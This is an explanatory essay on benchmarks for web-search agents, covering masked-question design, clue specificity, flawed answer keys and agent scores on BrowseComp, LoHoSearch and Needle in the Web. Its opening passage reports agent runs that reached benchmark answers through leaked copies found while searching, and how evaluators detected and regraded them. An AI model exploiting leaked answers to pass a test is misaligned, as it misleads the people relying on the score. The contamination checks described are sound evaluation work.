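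Some of the rise could come from leaked answers. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly appear in papers, leaderboards and logs. Anthropic looked for runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an answer in an unintended way. An improved check found three more cases in the single-agent test, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The same check flagged 11 cases in the multi-agent test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. Leaks found while searching therefore seem to have had little effect on these scores, but this kind of check cannot rule out that a model saw some answers in training.

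Much like the exact lookups it replaced, BrowseComp can no longer rank the best agents, though it still distinguishes strong agents from weak ones. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.1 percentage points, or about 14 of 1,266 questions, a gap small enough that it could be due to luck. Benchmark makers have responded with even harder masked questions, including a set from Zhao and colleagues on which no model they tested scored above 35%.

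### What exact lookups are still good for

The complaint that exact lookups are too easy applies to tests of accuracy in which the model has a search engine. Exact lookups are still useful for measuring how reliable a model is, how many resources it uses on a simple request, and whether it stops when it has the answer.

SimpleQA grades wrong answers separately from questions the model declined to answer. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o attempted almost every question and got 60.8% wrong, while Claude got 36.1% wrong and left 35.0% unanswered.

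Wei and colleagues suggest a score that adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts a penalty p for each wrong one, and gives nothing for a question left unanswered. With p = 1, GPT-4o gets 38.2 − 60.8 = −22.6 points per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 28.9 − 36.1 = −7.2. A larger penalty would widen Claude's lead. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A guess may be fine for someone checking a date for a pub quiz, but a journalist would probably prefer the model to say it doesn't know.

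The same questions can test how well a model can estimate its chance of being right. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. They also asked the same question 100 times and found that a model's more frequent answers were more likely to be correct. Models also state their confidence on BrowseComp, but their errors there are harder to interpret because a wrong answer may come from a bad query, a missing page or a misread clue. With an exact lookup, the right page is usually easy to find, so a wrong answer from an agent with search tools more likely means that it misread the page or never looked for it.

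Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets isolated facts right will also get them right in a longer answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) introduces a test of this, which asks a model five factual questions separately and then all five in a single query. Exact lookups suit this test because each question has the same correct answer in both versions.

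Evaluators still compare the newest models on factual knowledge and cost, among other things. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of factual knowledge. It also reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matches the older GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of abilities at about 15% of the cost per task. For an agent that handles many simple requests, that saving could easily matter more than a few points on BrowseComp.

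Exact lookups make wasted effort easy to see. If one or two searches are enough to find out who won an award, an agent that makes twenty is slower and more expensive than it needs to be. If an agent makes twenty searches on a masked question, it is hard to tell how many were necessary.

Li and colleagues trained their agent only on hard questions and noticed that it sometimes made several tool calls on seemingly simple ones. In many of these cases, it was confirming an answer with a second source. This can be worthwhile, since Wei and colleagues found that reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. But if the first two sources agree, the agent should usually stop searching.

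## What removing a name does to the search

A masked question often contains more information about its target than a question that names it. The agent still needs more searches because it can't search for the name, a rare string that leads straight to a few pages. Each masked clue fits many pages, so the agent has to combine clues to narrow them down.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical collection of a million pages, one page is the biography of a chess player, whose name appears on 40 pages, including the biography. A masked question replaces the name with the clues that the person played chess professionally, wrote a mathematics textbook and was born in Riga. The chess clue fits 2,000 pages, the textbook clue 500 and the Riga clue 300.

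Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, proposed measuring a search term's specificity by how many documents use it, rather than by what it means. The usual formula is log₂(N / n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the term. This is related to the BM25 weight but simpler. The result is in bits, and each bit halves the number of pages that could still be the target. The formula also works for a clue if n is the number of pages that fit it.

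| What the question gives | Matching pages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The player's name | 40 | 14.6 |
| Played chess professionally | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| Wrote a mathematics textbook | 500 | 11.0 |
| Born in Riga | 300 | 11.7 |

Singling out one page in a million takes 19.9 bits. The name falls 5.3 bits short, so 40 pages remain. The three clues add up to 31.6 bits if they are independent, meaning that a page that fits one is no more or less likely to fit another. The expected number of other pages that fit all three by chance is then 1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.0003 = 0.0003, so a page that fits all three is almost certainly the right one.

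No single clue narrows the search nearly as much as the name. An agent that searches only for people born in Riga gets 300 pages, and if the search engine lists them in no useful order, the biography has a 1 in 30 chance of being among the first ten. The chance is 1 in 50 for the textbook clue and 1 in 200 for the chess clue. Searching for the name leaves 40 pages, and the agent may not need the biography, because most of the other 39 probably contain useful information about the same person.

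Two clues would often be enough to identify the right page if the agent could apply them together. The clues about Riga and the textbook would leave an expected 0.15 wrong pages, Riga and chess 0.6, and chess and the textbook one.

### Why one query is rarely enough

In principle, the agent could put all three clues into one query. A lexical retriever adds up the weights of the matching words, and Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* shows that this sum is the right way to combine them when the terms are independent. The biography would score 31.6, while a page that matches only two clues would score at most 22.7.

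This only works if the pages use the same words as the query. Dense retrievers can match different wordings, but they give each page a single similarity score, so a page can rank high without fitting every clue.

Some search tools let an agent require that a page meet every condition. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Sieve, in which the agent writes queries with AND, OR and NOT. Sieve first collects the pages that meet the conditions and then ranks them. This filtering raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three ranking methods and three question sets. However, between 36.8% and 53.7% of the searches found no page that met every condition, so Sieve fell back on looser matches. A search that joins clues with AND can return nothing even when exactly one answer fits them all.

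The facts may also be on different pages. The agent that identified Joey Hess read about the fridge in one place and the Edinburgh conference in another. If no page mentions both, the agent can't find the person by searching for a page that fits both clues. It can instead list candidates from one clue and look up each one to check the others, which is why masked questions can take so many searches.

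Sometimes a single page covers most of the clues. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long question about a Pacific holding company that grew out of businesses in Apia in the early 1900s, started by someone who had made a career in hospitality. The agent searched for "Apia Samoa early 1900s holding company founded by hospitality entrepreneur", and one of the snippets returned named the answer, Grey Investment Group. *REDSearcher* (2026) measures how spread out the evidence is by the smallest number of documents that together contain all the facts needed, which may well be one for this question.

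A question can also omit a name but keep another string that is just as rare. Another of Deng and colleagues' examples asks for a Canadian union leader who said that the people of the province "want to work, not protest". The agent put the phrase in its query almost unchanged and found Jack Munro in its second round of searching.

### Clues that overlap

Multiplying the fractions, as in the chess example, is correct only if the clues are independent, and often they aren't. Robertson notes that good query terms tend to appear in the same documents, which is unsurprising if they describe the same subject.

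Suppose the question says that the player is a grandmaster instead of mentioning a textbook, and that 500 pages fit this clue too. Nearly all grandmasters have played professionally, so the chess clue now rules out almost nobody. The information it provides falls from 9.0 bits to about zero, which leaves the agent with only two useful clues out of three. The expected number of wrong pages rises from 0.0003 to 500 × 300 / 1,000,000 = 0.15.

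The Riga clue could be replaced with a medal at the Chess Olympiad, which 300 pages also fit. If every medallist is a professional and a grandmaster, all 300 pages fit all three clues. The clues still match 2,000, 500 and 300 pages, but there are now 299 wrong candidates instead of practically none. The number of clues and the number of pages that match each one are therefore not enough to tell whether a question has a single answer.

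Someone has to work out which candidates the sets share. *QUEST* (2023), a collection of search requests with several right answers each, did this for pairs of Wikipedia categories. The target was categories with more than 50 members each and an overlap of only 2 to 20, because such combinations were expected to be hard.

In *CocoonBench*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) require that exactly one thing fit all the clues and that every clue be necessary. They test whether each clue is necessary by deleting it and checking that the answer becomes ambiguous. One of their questions identifies a film by a family tie of its director, the archive that restored it, and details of its studio and release. Without the studio and release details, a second film also fits. The original chess question would probably fail this test, since there is an 86% chance that Riga and the textbook identify the player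 without the chess clue.

### LoHoSearch

Zhao and colleagues built their benchmark, LoHoSearch, around the sizes of candidate sets. They argue that people who write questions by hand cannot see how many things fit each clue. Their software can count them, using a network of 7.62 million pages from the English Wikipedia and the 265 million links between them. For a link from a thing A to a thing B, they define the search space as

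S(A → B) = {e : e has the same type as A, and e links to B}.

If A is an album and B is a songwriter, the search space is all the albums whose pages link to that songwriter.

The answer to one question is *The Best of No Angels*, a compilation album. According to the clues, it includes singles from an album by a group formed on a reality television series, a track by a songwriter who shares a name with the winner of a certain award, and tracks by a producer who studied a subject with three classic methods (evidently social work). The question names none of these people or albums.

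The search space may be smaller or larger than the number of candidates the agent faces. The formula takes B as known, but the agent does not yet know who the producer is. If five producers fit the description and each has 40 albums, the agent may have to consider up to 200 albums. *WebShaper* (2025) writes this kind of uncertainty as a union of sets, and several conditions on the same target as an intersection. Zhao and colleagues also count every album that links to the producer, including those that mention the person for some other reason, so the clue may fit fewer albums than the formula suggests.

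The benchmark has 282 questions with a tree structure and 262 with a graph structure. A tree question, such as the one about the album, links the answer to three other things. Each link alone must leave more than three candidates, any two together must leave more than one, and all three must leave exactly one. One or two further links describe each of the three connected things, and these must also leave more than one possibility. The agent therefore cannot be sure of the producer, for instance, until it has checked the possible producers against the rest of the question.

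Under these rules, a search space can have as few as four candidates, and a clue counts as necessary if it rules out just one wrong candidate. Many of the actual search spaces must be larger than that, since Zhao and colleagues found them substantially larger than BrowseComp's for things that are about equally well known.

Graph questions each have about ten hidden things with many links between them. One asks for a comedian who toured with a musical group, and the answer is Joseph Scrimshaw. He and the group performed at the same recurring event, and he recorded a comedy album at another event where the group was once guest of honour. The agent cannot easily identify the group, the events and the comedian one at a time, because most of the clues involve two of them. To check that the answer was unique, the software searched the whole network for another set of things with the same types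 and links.

*REDSearcher* measures this kind of entanglement by treewidth, a number from graph theory. To find it, one divides the unknowns into overlapping groups, so that any two linked unknowns share at least one group and the groups form a tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, using the division that makes that group as small as possible. A chain divides into pairs, so its treewidth is 1. A loop of three unknowns has to stay in one group, so its treewidth is 2. *REDSearcher* estimates that solving a question takes roughly N · d^(k+1) checks, where N is the number of steps, d the number of candidates at each step and k the treewidth. With five steps and ten candidates per step, a chain takes about 500 checks and a question with a loop about 5,000.

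The formula doesn't account for the agent's existing knowledge. In one example with a treewidth of 2, the task is to name the 1990 gangster film in which the director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. Many models would identify it as *The Godfather Part III* without checking any combinations. To make such guesses less likely, Zhao and colleagues chose things that few other Wikipedia pages link to.

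### How agents did on LoHoSearch

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on the 544 questions. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 34.74% correctly, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 15.99% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 15.62%, even though Anthropic had reported 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. The comparison is not quite fair, because Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models at their default setting, without extended reasoning. These models would probably do better with it, as would several newer ones.

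Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 58.84% on BrowseComp and 10.02% on LoHoSearch. Its correct runs averaged 61 tool calls on LoHoSearch and 35 on BrowseComp. The gap in tool calls probably understates the difference in difficulty, because the few LoHoSearch questions the model got right were presumably among the easier ones.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to difficulty, since an agent may find the answer early and spend the rest of the run checking it. Deng and colleagues tested an agent on OpenSeeker, an open training set, and found that its successful runs averaged 50.2 retrieval calls, though the right answer first appeared after an average of 2.5 rounds.

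DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 11.89% of the tree questions and 8.01% of the graph questions, or about 34 and 21 questions respectively. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the links that prevent an agent from splitting a graph question into parts. That is plausible, but with so few correct answers, the gap could be due to chance. Graph questions also average 12.5 links, compared with 6.9 for tree questions, so they may be harder because there is more to find and check.

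The team also tried several ways of managing the context window as it filled. When a run had used 80% of the window, the agent either summarised its progress or discarded its previous tool calls and started again from the question. In some versions, it also had to check that all the conditions were met before answering.

| Method | BrowseComp | LoHoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| No context management | 58.84% | 10.02% |
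| Summarise | 63.90% | 11.31% |
| Start again | 67.10% | 12.41% |
| Summarise and verify | 67.81% | 15.35% |
| Start again and verify | 72.87% | 16.82% |

The best method added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on LoHoSearch. Zhao and colleagues take the smaller gain as a sign that current methods are inadequate for harder questions. But the relative gain was larger on LoHoSearch, where the agent got about two-thirds more answers right, compared with a quarter more on BrowseComp.

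On BrowseComp, starting again added 8.3 points and verification added another 5.8. On LoHoSearch, verification helped more than starting again, adding 4.4 points compared with 2.4. This may be because LoHoSearch has more candidates that fit most of the clues, so an agent settles for a wrong one more often if it isn't made to check.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better with repeated attempts. When it tried every question 16 times, its pass@1 was 9.3% and its pass@16 was 38.3%. If its chance of success had been 9.3% on every question, 16 independent tries would have solved about 79% of them. The questions must therefore differ widely in difficulty for this agent, which almost never solves many of them but has a fair chance on some. Choosing the model's most confident answer scored 24.6%, better than taking a vote among the 16 answers. The model's confidence was therefore useful for comparing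 answers, even though it was a poor estimate of accuracy.

### How much the low scores prove

Before the final human review, Zhao and colleagues removed the questions that an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 could answer repeatedly. Almost any set of questions will look hard after such a filter, whatever the size of its candidate sets, so low scores on LoHoSearch are weak evidence that large candidate sets make it hard. The filter may also have made the benchmark harder for some models than others, since it selected for one model's weaknesses.

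Some questions might also have more than one right answer. Annotators confirmed a unique answer for 70.8% of the questions. For the other 29.2%, they found no alternative but could not rule one out. The software checks for other answers only among the links in its copy of Wikipedia, so one could exist elsewhere on the web. But even if GPT-5.5 had failed every doubtful question, more than half of its errors would still have been on questions with a confirmed unique answer.

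Deng and colleagues offer more direct evidence that how a question is built affects its difficulty. Their method uses obscure subjects, facts from several sources, clues that reveal little on their own, and vague descriptions in place of exact values. They removed these and other safeguards one after another and tested an agent on 3,000 questions. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 92.0%, and its successful runs averaged 30.7 retrieval calls, down from 92.3. Because the removals were cumulative, these figures don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

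### Four sources of difficulty

A masked question can be hard because its clues fit many candidates, it has many clues, the agent must find many things one after another, or the hidden names are obscure. Benchmark makers often increase several of these difficulties at once, but each affects the search differently.

The number of candidates matters most when an agent has to check them one by one. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding one item among N in no useful order takes (N + 1) / 2 checks on average. For the 300 pages about people from Riga, that is about 150 checks. An agent limited to 60 checks will find the right page one time in five.

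A search engine can often do this filtering itself, which makes a large set of candidates much less of an obstacle. Wu and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a piano ballad of over four minutes that Jay Chou released in 2003. Chou has many songs, but an agent can put all the conditions into one query and probably get a short list. To prevent this, they ask for items that match a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a name but useless as a search query. The agent then has to compute the code for every candidate. When the task required this across seven separate lists, GPT-5 succeeded in 27.5% of its attempts, the best result among nine models from 2025 and earlier.

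More clues can make a question harder or easier. Each clue gives the agent more to check for every candidate, which Zhao and colleagues stress, but it also gives the agent another place to start. One of Deng and colleagues' questions asks for a year and gives four clues, including a refugee convention, a martial arts contest and the first regular colour broadcast by an American television network. The agent searched for the broadcast alone, found June 1951, and only then looked into the other three clues.

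Deng and colleagues call a group of clues "identifying" if only the right answer satisfies all of them. An agent can use whichever identifying group is easiest to find evidence for, so adding clues to a question may create an easier group. Requiring every clue to be necessary prevents this, but two clues may still be enough to rule out everything except the answer and one other candidate. Questions with few clues can still be hard. Of the 200 questions by Zeng and colleagues, 170 have only two clues, and the best of ten models averaged 69.7% on all 200.

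Chain length is the number of things an agent has to find in sequence, each leading to the next. It sets the minimum number of searches, but the search isn't hard if every step has an obvious answer, as with the older multi-hop questions. The main danger in that case, as Wu and colleagues point out, is that mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error 35% of the time. Chains become much harder when each step has many candidates and the agent cannot tell which is right until later.

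An agent can more easily guess a name removed from a question if the name is well known. When a question described a legendary queen through a Roman conqueror and a naval battle, Deng and colleagues' agent proposed Cleopatra before its first search and then used her name in a query. Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden people and things in BrowseComp have many more Wikipedia pages linking to them than those in LoHoSearch. The comparison is rough, because they had to reconstruct BrowseComp's hidden names from agents' runs or with a language model, but it suggests that an agent can guess more of the hidden names in BrowseComp than in LoHoSearch.

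A name can also be obscure because it is available only in certain languages. In one question from Zeng and colleagues, the agent must identify the town of Čelinac through a church and a person. In the data they used, the church has a usable name only in French and the person only in Serbian. Across their benchmark, about two-thirds of the errors they could classify occurred before the agent had searched or read in all the languages it needed.

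Rarer names make more useful queries. In the collection of a million pages, a name that appears on five pages provides 17.6 bits of information, while one that appears on 5,000 provides only 7.6. Masking the rarer name therefore takes a better query away from the agent, which is also less likely to guess that name.

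## How questions are masked, and whether masking makes them hard

People, and increasingly language models, usually mask questions by blurring dates and numbers, describing things instead of naming them, and deleting clues that reveal too much. Masking probably makes questions harder, but few experiments vary only the masking, so it is hard to say how much of the difficulty of a test like BrowseComp comes from it. Scores on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, Needle in the Web, are lower for hard requests than for easy ones, but for a reason other than masking.

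### Ways to mask a clue

The simplest technique is to replace an exact detail with a vaguer one. Deng and colleagues turn 1863 into "the second half of the nineteenth century", 16,000 into "more than ten thousand" and the International Monetary Fund into "an international financial institution". Li and colleagues sometimes leave part of a name visible, as in an institution founded by someone "with the initial 'F'".

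The right replacement depends on the subject. *QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) generates Chinese medical questions to train a search agent. It replaces people's names with their occupations or relationships, place names with what the places are used for, and medical terms with symptoms or descriptions of the disease process. The rewriting model first searches for background on each item, because it needs that information to describe a rare disease accurately.

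*Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) masks clues more selectively. A model tries to name the answer from the description alone and explains which clues it used. If it succeeds, a model given another prompt picks the most revealing clue and blurs or deletes it. For example, "founded by Steve Jobs" becomes "founded by a Silicon Valley entrepreneur whose name starts with 'S'".

Some of Deng and colleagues' replacements are closer to puzzles. Hannah becomes a person whose given name is a palindrome, and 17,921 becomes "a five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20". The prime clue rules out far more numbers than "more than ten thousand" does, but it is useless as a search query and only helps to check a candidate. Masking can therefore make a search harder even when the new clue narrows down the answer quite well.

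### One question at three levels

*DeepResearch-9K* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 9,000 questions with three levels of masking. Light masking replaces the main names with synonyms or close descriptions, such as "the capital of China" for Beijing. Moderate masking removes the names, exact dates and places of one or two key things. Heavy masking removes every identifier in the question.

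The table shows a question about the 1976 FA Cup final at each of these levels. The question is adapted from an example in *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), and its answer is the 83rd minute.

| Masking | Question |
|---|---|
| None | In what minute did Southampton score the winning goal in the 1976 FA Cup final? |
| Light | In what minute did the Saints score the winning goal in the 1976 final of English football's oldest cup? |
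| Moderate | In the mid-1970s, a Second Division club won English football's oldest cup by beating one of the country's biggest teams. In what minute did it score the winning goal? |
| Heavy | A football club from outside the top division won a national cup in the second half of the twentieth century by beating a much bigger club. In what minute did it score the only goal? |

Light masking adds almost no difficulty, because "the Saints" is Southampton's nickname and a search engine will return the same pages for either name. With moderate masking, the agent needs an extra step, such as opening a list of FA Cup finals and looking for the one that fits.

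The heavily masked question no longer has a single answer. It also fits Sunderland's win in 1973 and West Ham's in 1980, and wins in other countries may fit too. The writer could fix this by adding that the winning club's chairman had once refereed the deciding match of a World Cup, a fact that Liu and colleagues use in their version. But very few people have refereed such a match, so the new clue would also make an excellent search query, and the question might be easier than the writer intended.

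A heavily masked question often needs more clues to single out an answer, because each clue is vaguer. It therefore tends to differ from the plain question in its facts as well as its wording, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of masking in an experiment.

### Checking a masked question

After each round of masking, Lin and colleagues' model checks whether the question is worded naturally, contains no names, can't be answered by a model from memory, and still has exactly one answer. The process takes at least five rounds. *Search More, Think Less* also requires that the answer can still be found through search.

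The check for natural wording is meant to catch rewrites that change the original question. *ObfusQAte* (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) prints several versions of "What is the capital of Australia?" One asks whether "the principal federal city" has more people than a city known for horse racing, or whether it rivals one with a famous harbour. The expected answer is still "Canberra", although the question does not ask for the city's name. Annotators had reviewed the set, and the paper presents this example as a success.

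The clues also have to stay true. Wu, He and colleagues introduce their dataset with a question about the Codex Sinaiticus, an early manuscript of the Bible. The question asks which library holds part of the manuscript in a city "once divided during the Cold War", and the stored answer is Leipzig University Library. The clue is false, because Leipzig was in East Germany and the divided city was Berlin. The agent in the printed log accepts Leipzig anyway, but an agent that checked the clue carefully would have rejected the stored answer.

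When clues are too vague, more than one answer can fit them. One of Deng and colleagues' draft questions asked for a politician, with clues that mentioned "a certain European capital", "a certain year" and "a region". An unrelated person also fitted, so the team changed the first clue to the capital of "a federal republic in Central Europe" and narrowed the other two. They make such repairs when a strong search agent fails to solve a draft. In a manual check of 50 of these drafts, 72% had a unique answer before the repair and 90% afterwards. More than a quarter of the checked drafts were therefore ambiguous at first, and this ambiguity accounted for at least part of their difficulty.

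Ambiguity also partly explains why o4-mini correctly answered only 47.3% of the questions in SailorFog-QA, WebSailor's training set, and DeepSeek-R1 only 38.9%. Li and colleagues say that the stored answer at least always satisfies the clues, but one of their two printed examples suggests otherwise. It asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital, and the stored answer is the Rue de Rivoli, a street in Paris, so a better agent would not score any higher on that question.

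To prevent guessing, *Search More, Think Less* repeats its masking, for up to five rounds, until a model can no longer name the answer from the description. This check works against the one for uniqueness, because a model will also fail to name the answer if the description fits several things or nothing, so broken questions pass easily.

Lin and colleagues guard against this with a final filter. Several models try to answer each question with search tools, and a single model also tries it repeatedly. They keep a question only if every run reaches the stored answer, ignoring runs that failed for technical reasons. This should remove most of the broken questions, but it also removes any that are too hard for at least one of the models. The remaining questions can still take a lot of searching. Counting only questions it solved at least once, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch averaged 27.2 tool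 calls on a sample of Lin and colleagues' data and 32.3 on BrowseComp.

### Needle in the Web

Each of the 663 requests in Needle in the Web gives three masked claims and asks for one web page that mentions all of them. Wang and colleagues took 30 to 35 articles from each of seven sites: Wikipedia, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, the Open Library of Humanities, CNN, the travel site Lonely Planet, the music magazine Pitchfork and the photography site PetaPixel.

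A language model extracted factual claims from each article, and the software ranked them by how similar in meaning they were to the whole article. The top three claims went into an easy request, three from the middle into a medium one, and the bottom three into a hard one. A model masked the claims by replacing specifics with expressions such as "someone" or "a certain species", and another check discarded requests that the article did not support. This left 222 easy, 229 medium and 212 hard requests.

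The masking is sometimes very light. One medium request includes the claim that "on the CMMD dataset, GPT-5 reached a certain percentage abnormality detection". The request hides the percentage, which few people would search for, but names the model and the dataset, a collection of breast X-rays. When the agent DeepResearcher searched for those names, the top result was a paper on GPT-5 and mammograms that reported the figure.

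A language model grades the answers by reading the page the agent returns. An answer counts as correct if the page supports all three masked claims, even if the page is not the article the request came from. Wang and colleagues tested three commercial systems and three open-source agents. They also gave 84 of the requests to experts, with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
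|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.56% | 27.07% | 12.26% | 32.88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.40% | 30.13% | 13.21% | 30.17% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 53.60% | 31.44% | 13.68% | 33.18% |
| Search-R1 | 50.90% | 30.57% | 9.91% | 30.77% |
| DeepResearcher | 57.66% | 27.51% | 12.74% | 32.88% |
| CognitiveKernel-Pro | 16.67% | 12.66% | 7.55% | 12.37% |
| Experts | 85.7% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 81.0% |

The system scores are now mainly of historical interest. All six systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the commercial ones typically made only one or two searches per request. More recent agents, such as those Liu and Zhu studied, search much more and would probably score far higher.

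Wang and colleagues conclude that agents that succeed at complex reasoning searches, such as those in BrowseComp, still struggle with fuzzy ones. GPT-4o is a poor example of this because it scored only 1.9% on BrowseComp with browsing and did much better on Needle in the Web.

The experts were far ahead on the hard requests, and their success rate barely changed with difficulty. If the sample was split evenly across difficulty levels, they found the page for 24 of 28 easy requests and 22 of 28 at each of the other levels. They averaged 6 minutes 41 seconds on the hard requests and 5 minutes 27 seconds on the easy ones.

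Part of the gap came from the agents' tools. The open-source agents often got an empty page or an error when they tried to open a result, even on major sites such as CNN. Search-R1 also saw only the parts of a page that overlapped with the search snippet. This probably hurt it most on hard requests, because a minor claim is less likely to be near the text the search engine picks out. The experts could presumably open the page and read it.

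The agents also made mistakes that better tools would not have fixed. Some found pages that matched one clue and then ran a new search for another clue, as if the second search would filter the results of the first. CognitiveKernel-Pro, which can run code, often checked pages for the exact words of the masked claims. The pages did not contain those words because the masking had changed the wording.

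On the request about breast X-rays, Search-R1 found a news article on the GPT-5 study, then searched for the remaining clues one at a time. It had instructions to answer "No source found" if it failed, but it eventually searched for that phrase by mistake and got results that included a help page about a Linux error message.

### What the difficulty levels measure

Wang and colleagues masked the claims in the same way at every difficulty level, but varied how central the claims were to the article. An easy request about an album review might describe the album's overall sound, whereas a hard one might mention a venue that comes up once in the final paragraph. GPT-4o's fall from 58.56% to 12.26% therefore doesn't show the effect of making requests vaguer.

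This design tests centrality well because most articles supplied a request at each level, so the target pages stayed nearly the same while the choice of claims changed. The results suggest that these systems were much worse at finding a page through its minor details than through its main subject. This is probably due in large part to search engines, which tend to rank pages by their main subject. The scores cannot show the effect of masking, because nobody tested the systems on the same claims with the names and numbers left in.

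The evidence that each request has only one right answer also needs a correction. Wang and colleagues note that in six systems' attempts at 663 requests, only seven found a valid page other than the intended one. That is 0.2% of 3,978 attempts. But most attempts found no valid page at all, so they don't show whether a second one exists. The overall accuracies imply about 1,142 correct answers, and the alternatives made up 0.6% of those.

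This is still a small share, which suggests that second answers are rare among the requests the systems could solve. The evidence is weaker for the hard requests, which account for only about 147 of the correct answers. Second answers seem more likely among these, because a minor claim with its names removed could easily appear in an article about something else.

### Changing the masking and keeping the answer

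Ghosh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They started with 256 plain questions, mostly from TriviaQA, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write three versions of each with the same answer. One version replaces names with descriptions, so "Who invented the telephone?" becomes a question about the person who gave us the "ability to converse audibly across long distance". The other two also add distractions, such as the names of rival inventors or irrelevant facts about the period.

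Five models averaged 70.5% on the plain questions when they answered directly, without examples or step-by-step reasoning, and 40.6% when descriptions replaced the names. Their average fell further, to 27.4% on the version with wrong candidates and 31.6% on the version with irrelevant facts. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 68.0% to 84.4% on the plain questions and from 46.5% to 55.9% on the masked ones, so the gap between them grew.

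A loss of 30 points is large, but the models had no search tools. The experiment measures how well they recognise something from a description, which is only part of what an agent does. A search engine might reduce the loss, or increase it if the description makes a poor query.

Some of the loss also comes from bad rewriting. In one printed example, all four models can name Anita Loos as the author of *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*. The masked version falsely adds that the author is related to the creator of a popular series about a young wizard, and three of the four then answer wrongly. The version with irrelevant facts names Loos as a contemporary of the author, which rules her out. One model still answers "Anita Loos", which is correct according to the answer key. The grading was also strict, since answers had to match the key exactly apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing.

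Liu and colleagues provide the closest comparison for an agent with search tools. They had a language model explore the web and write initial questions, then rewrite each one five times without changing the answer. The rewriting removed revealing details and replaced names, dates and places with vaguer descriptions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 86.6% on the initial questions and 67.1% on the final ones. Its error rate rose by a factor of about 2.5, while the average number of turns with a tool call rose only from 7.9 to 9.9.

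In the printed example, the rewriting changed more than the wording. The initial question about the 1976 final includes Manchester United's name and the scorer's age at death. The final version omits both, but adds that the monarch never attended another such final and that the scorer's boyhood club had rejected him. It also includes the clue that a World Cup official "guided" the winning club to victory, which sounds like a description of its manager, but the official was its chairman. Some of the agent's extra errors could therefore come from misleading clues.

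These results also suggest that masking alone does not make a question as hard as BrowseComp's. Liu and colleagues used BrowseComp questions as examples and copied their vague style, yet Claude 4 Sonnet answered about two-thirds of the resulting questions, compared with 12.2% on BrowseComp. The gap must come from something else, probably the obscurity of BrowseComp's subjects, the number of candidates its clues allow, and its exclusion of questions that models or search engines could answer easily.

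Wu, He and colleagues' three levels don't isolate the effect of masking, because the more heavily masked questions also involve longer chains. A lightly masked question asks about one thing and should take one or two searches, a moderately masked one links three things, and a heavily masked one links five or six. Tongyi DeepResearch answered 72.47% of the lightly masked questions, 71.33% of the moderately masked ones and 23.73% of the heavily masked ones. Its average number of tool calls rose from 4.30 to 10.74 and then 20.23. The sharp drop in questions answered at the last level could come from the longer chain, the heavier masking or both.

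The small drop between the first two levels is more informative. The agent's accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points, even though both the masking and the chain became harder. Moderate masking therefore cannot have reduced accuracy much, unless the light questions were unusually flawed. They may have been flawed, since the agent got more than a quarter of them wrong although they were supposed to take only one or two searches.

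The number of tool calls is also a poor measure of how well the masking hid the answers, because the answers often came up early, as they did in OpenSeeker. Deng and colleagues gave 200 of the dataset's questions to another model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which got 49.5% right. Its successful runs averaged 47.8 retrieval calls, but the right answer first appeared after an average of 3.4 rounds. In 27.3% of the successful runs, the model named the answer before any search result contained it.

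Deng and colleagues' revisions offer some evidence that vaguer clues make an agent search more. When their test agent solved a draft question too quickly, they revised the question and ran the agent again. One draft asked for the director of a film and identified its release year through an aircraft "shot down by the Soviet Union" after leaving an airport with four runways. In the revision, they changed "the Soviet Union" to "a certain country during the Cold War" and removed the mention of the runways. Across all such drafts, successful runs averaged 28.7 retrieval calls before the revision and 55.6 afterwards.

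Masking probably explains part of that increase, but the revisions also removed some facts and replaced others. The team had selected many of these drafts because one run had been short. Run length is partly luck, so a second run would probably have been longer on average even without the revisions.

The evidence for agents is therefore limited. It suggests that masking makes them search more and get more answers wrong, but it doesn't show how much. Wang and colleagues stored the original claims behind every masked request, so their data would allow a cleaner test with little extra work. Giving the same agent both versions would keep the target page, the facts and the number of clues the same. The difference in accuracy might understate the effect of heavier masking, though, because some of their requests still contain easily searchable names such as "GPT-5".

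## Finding an answer versus already knowing it

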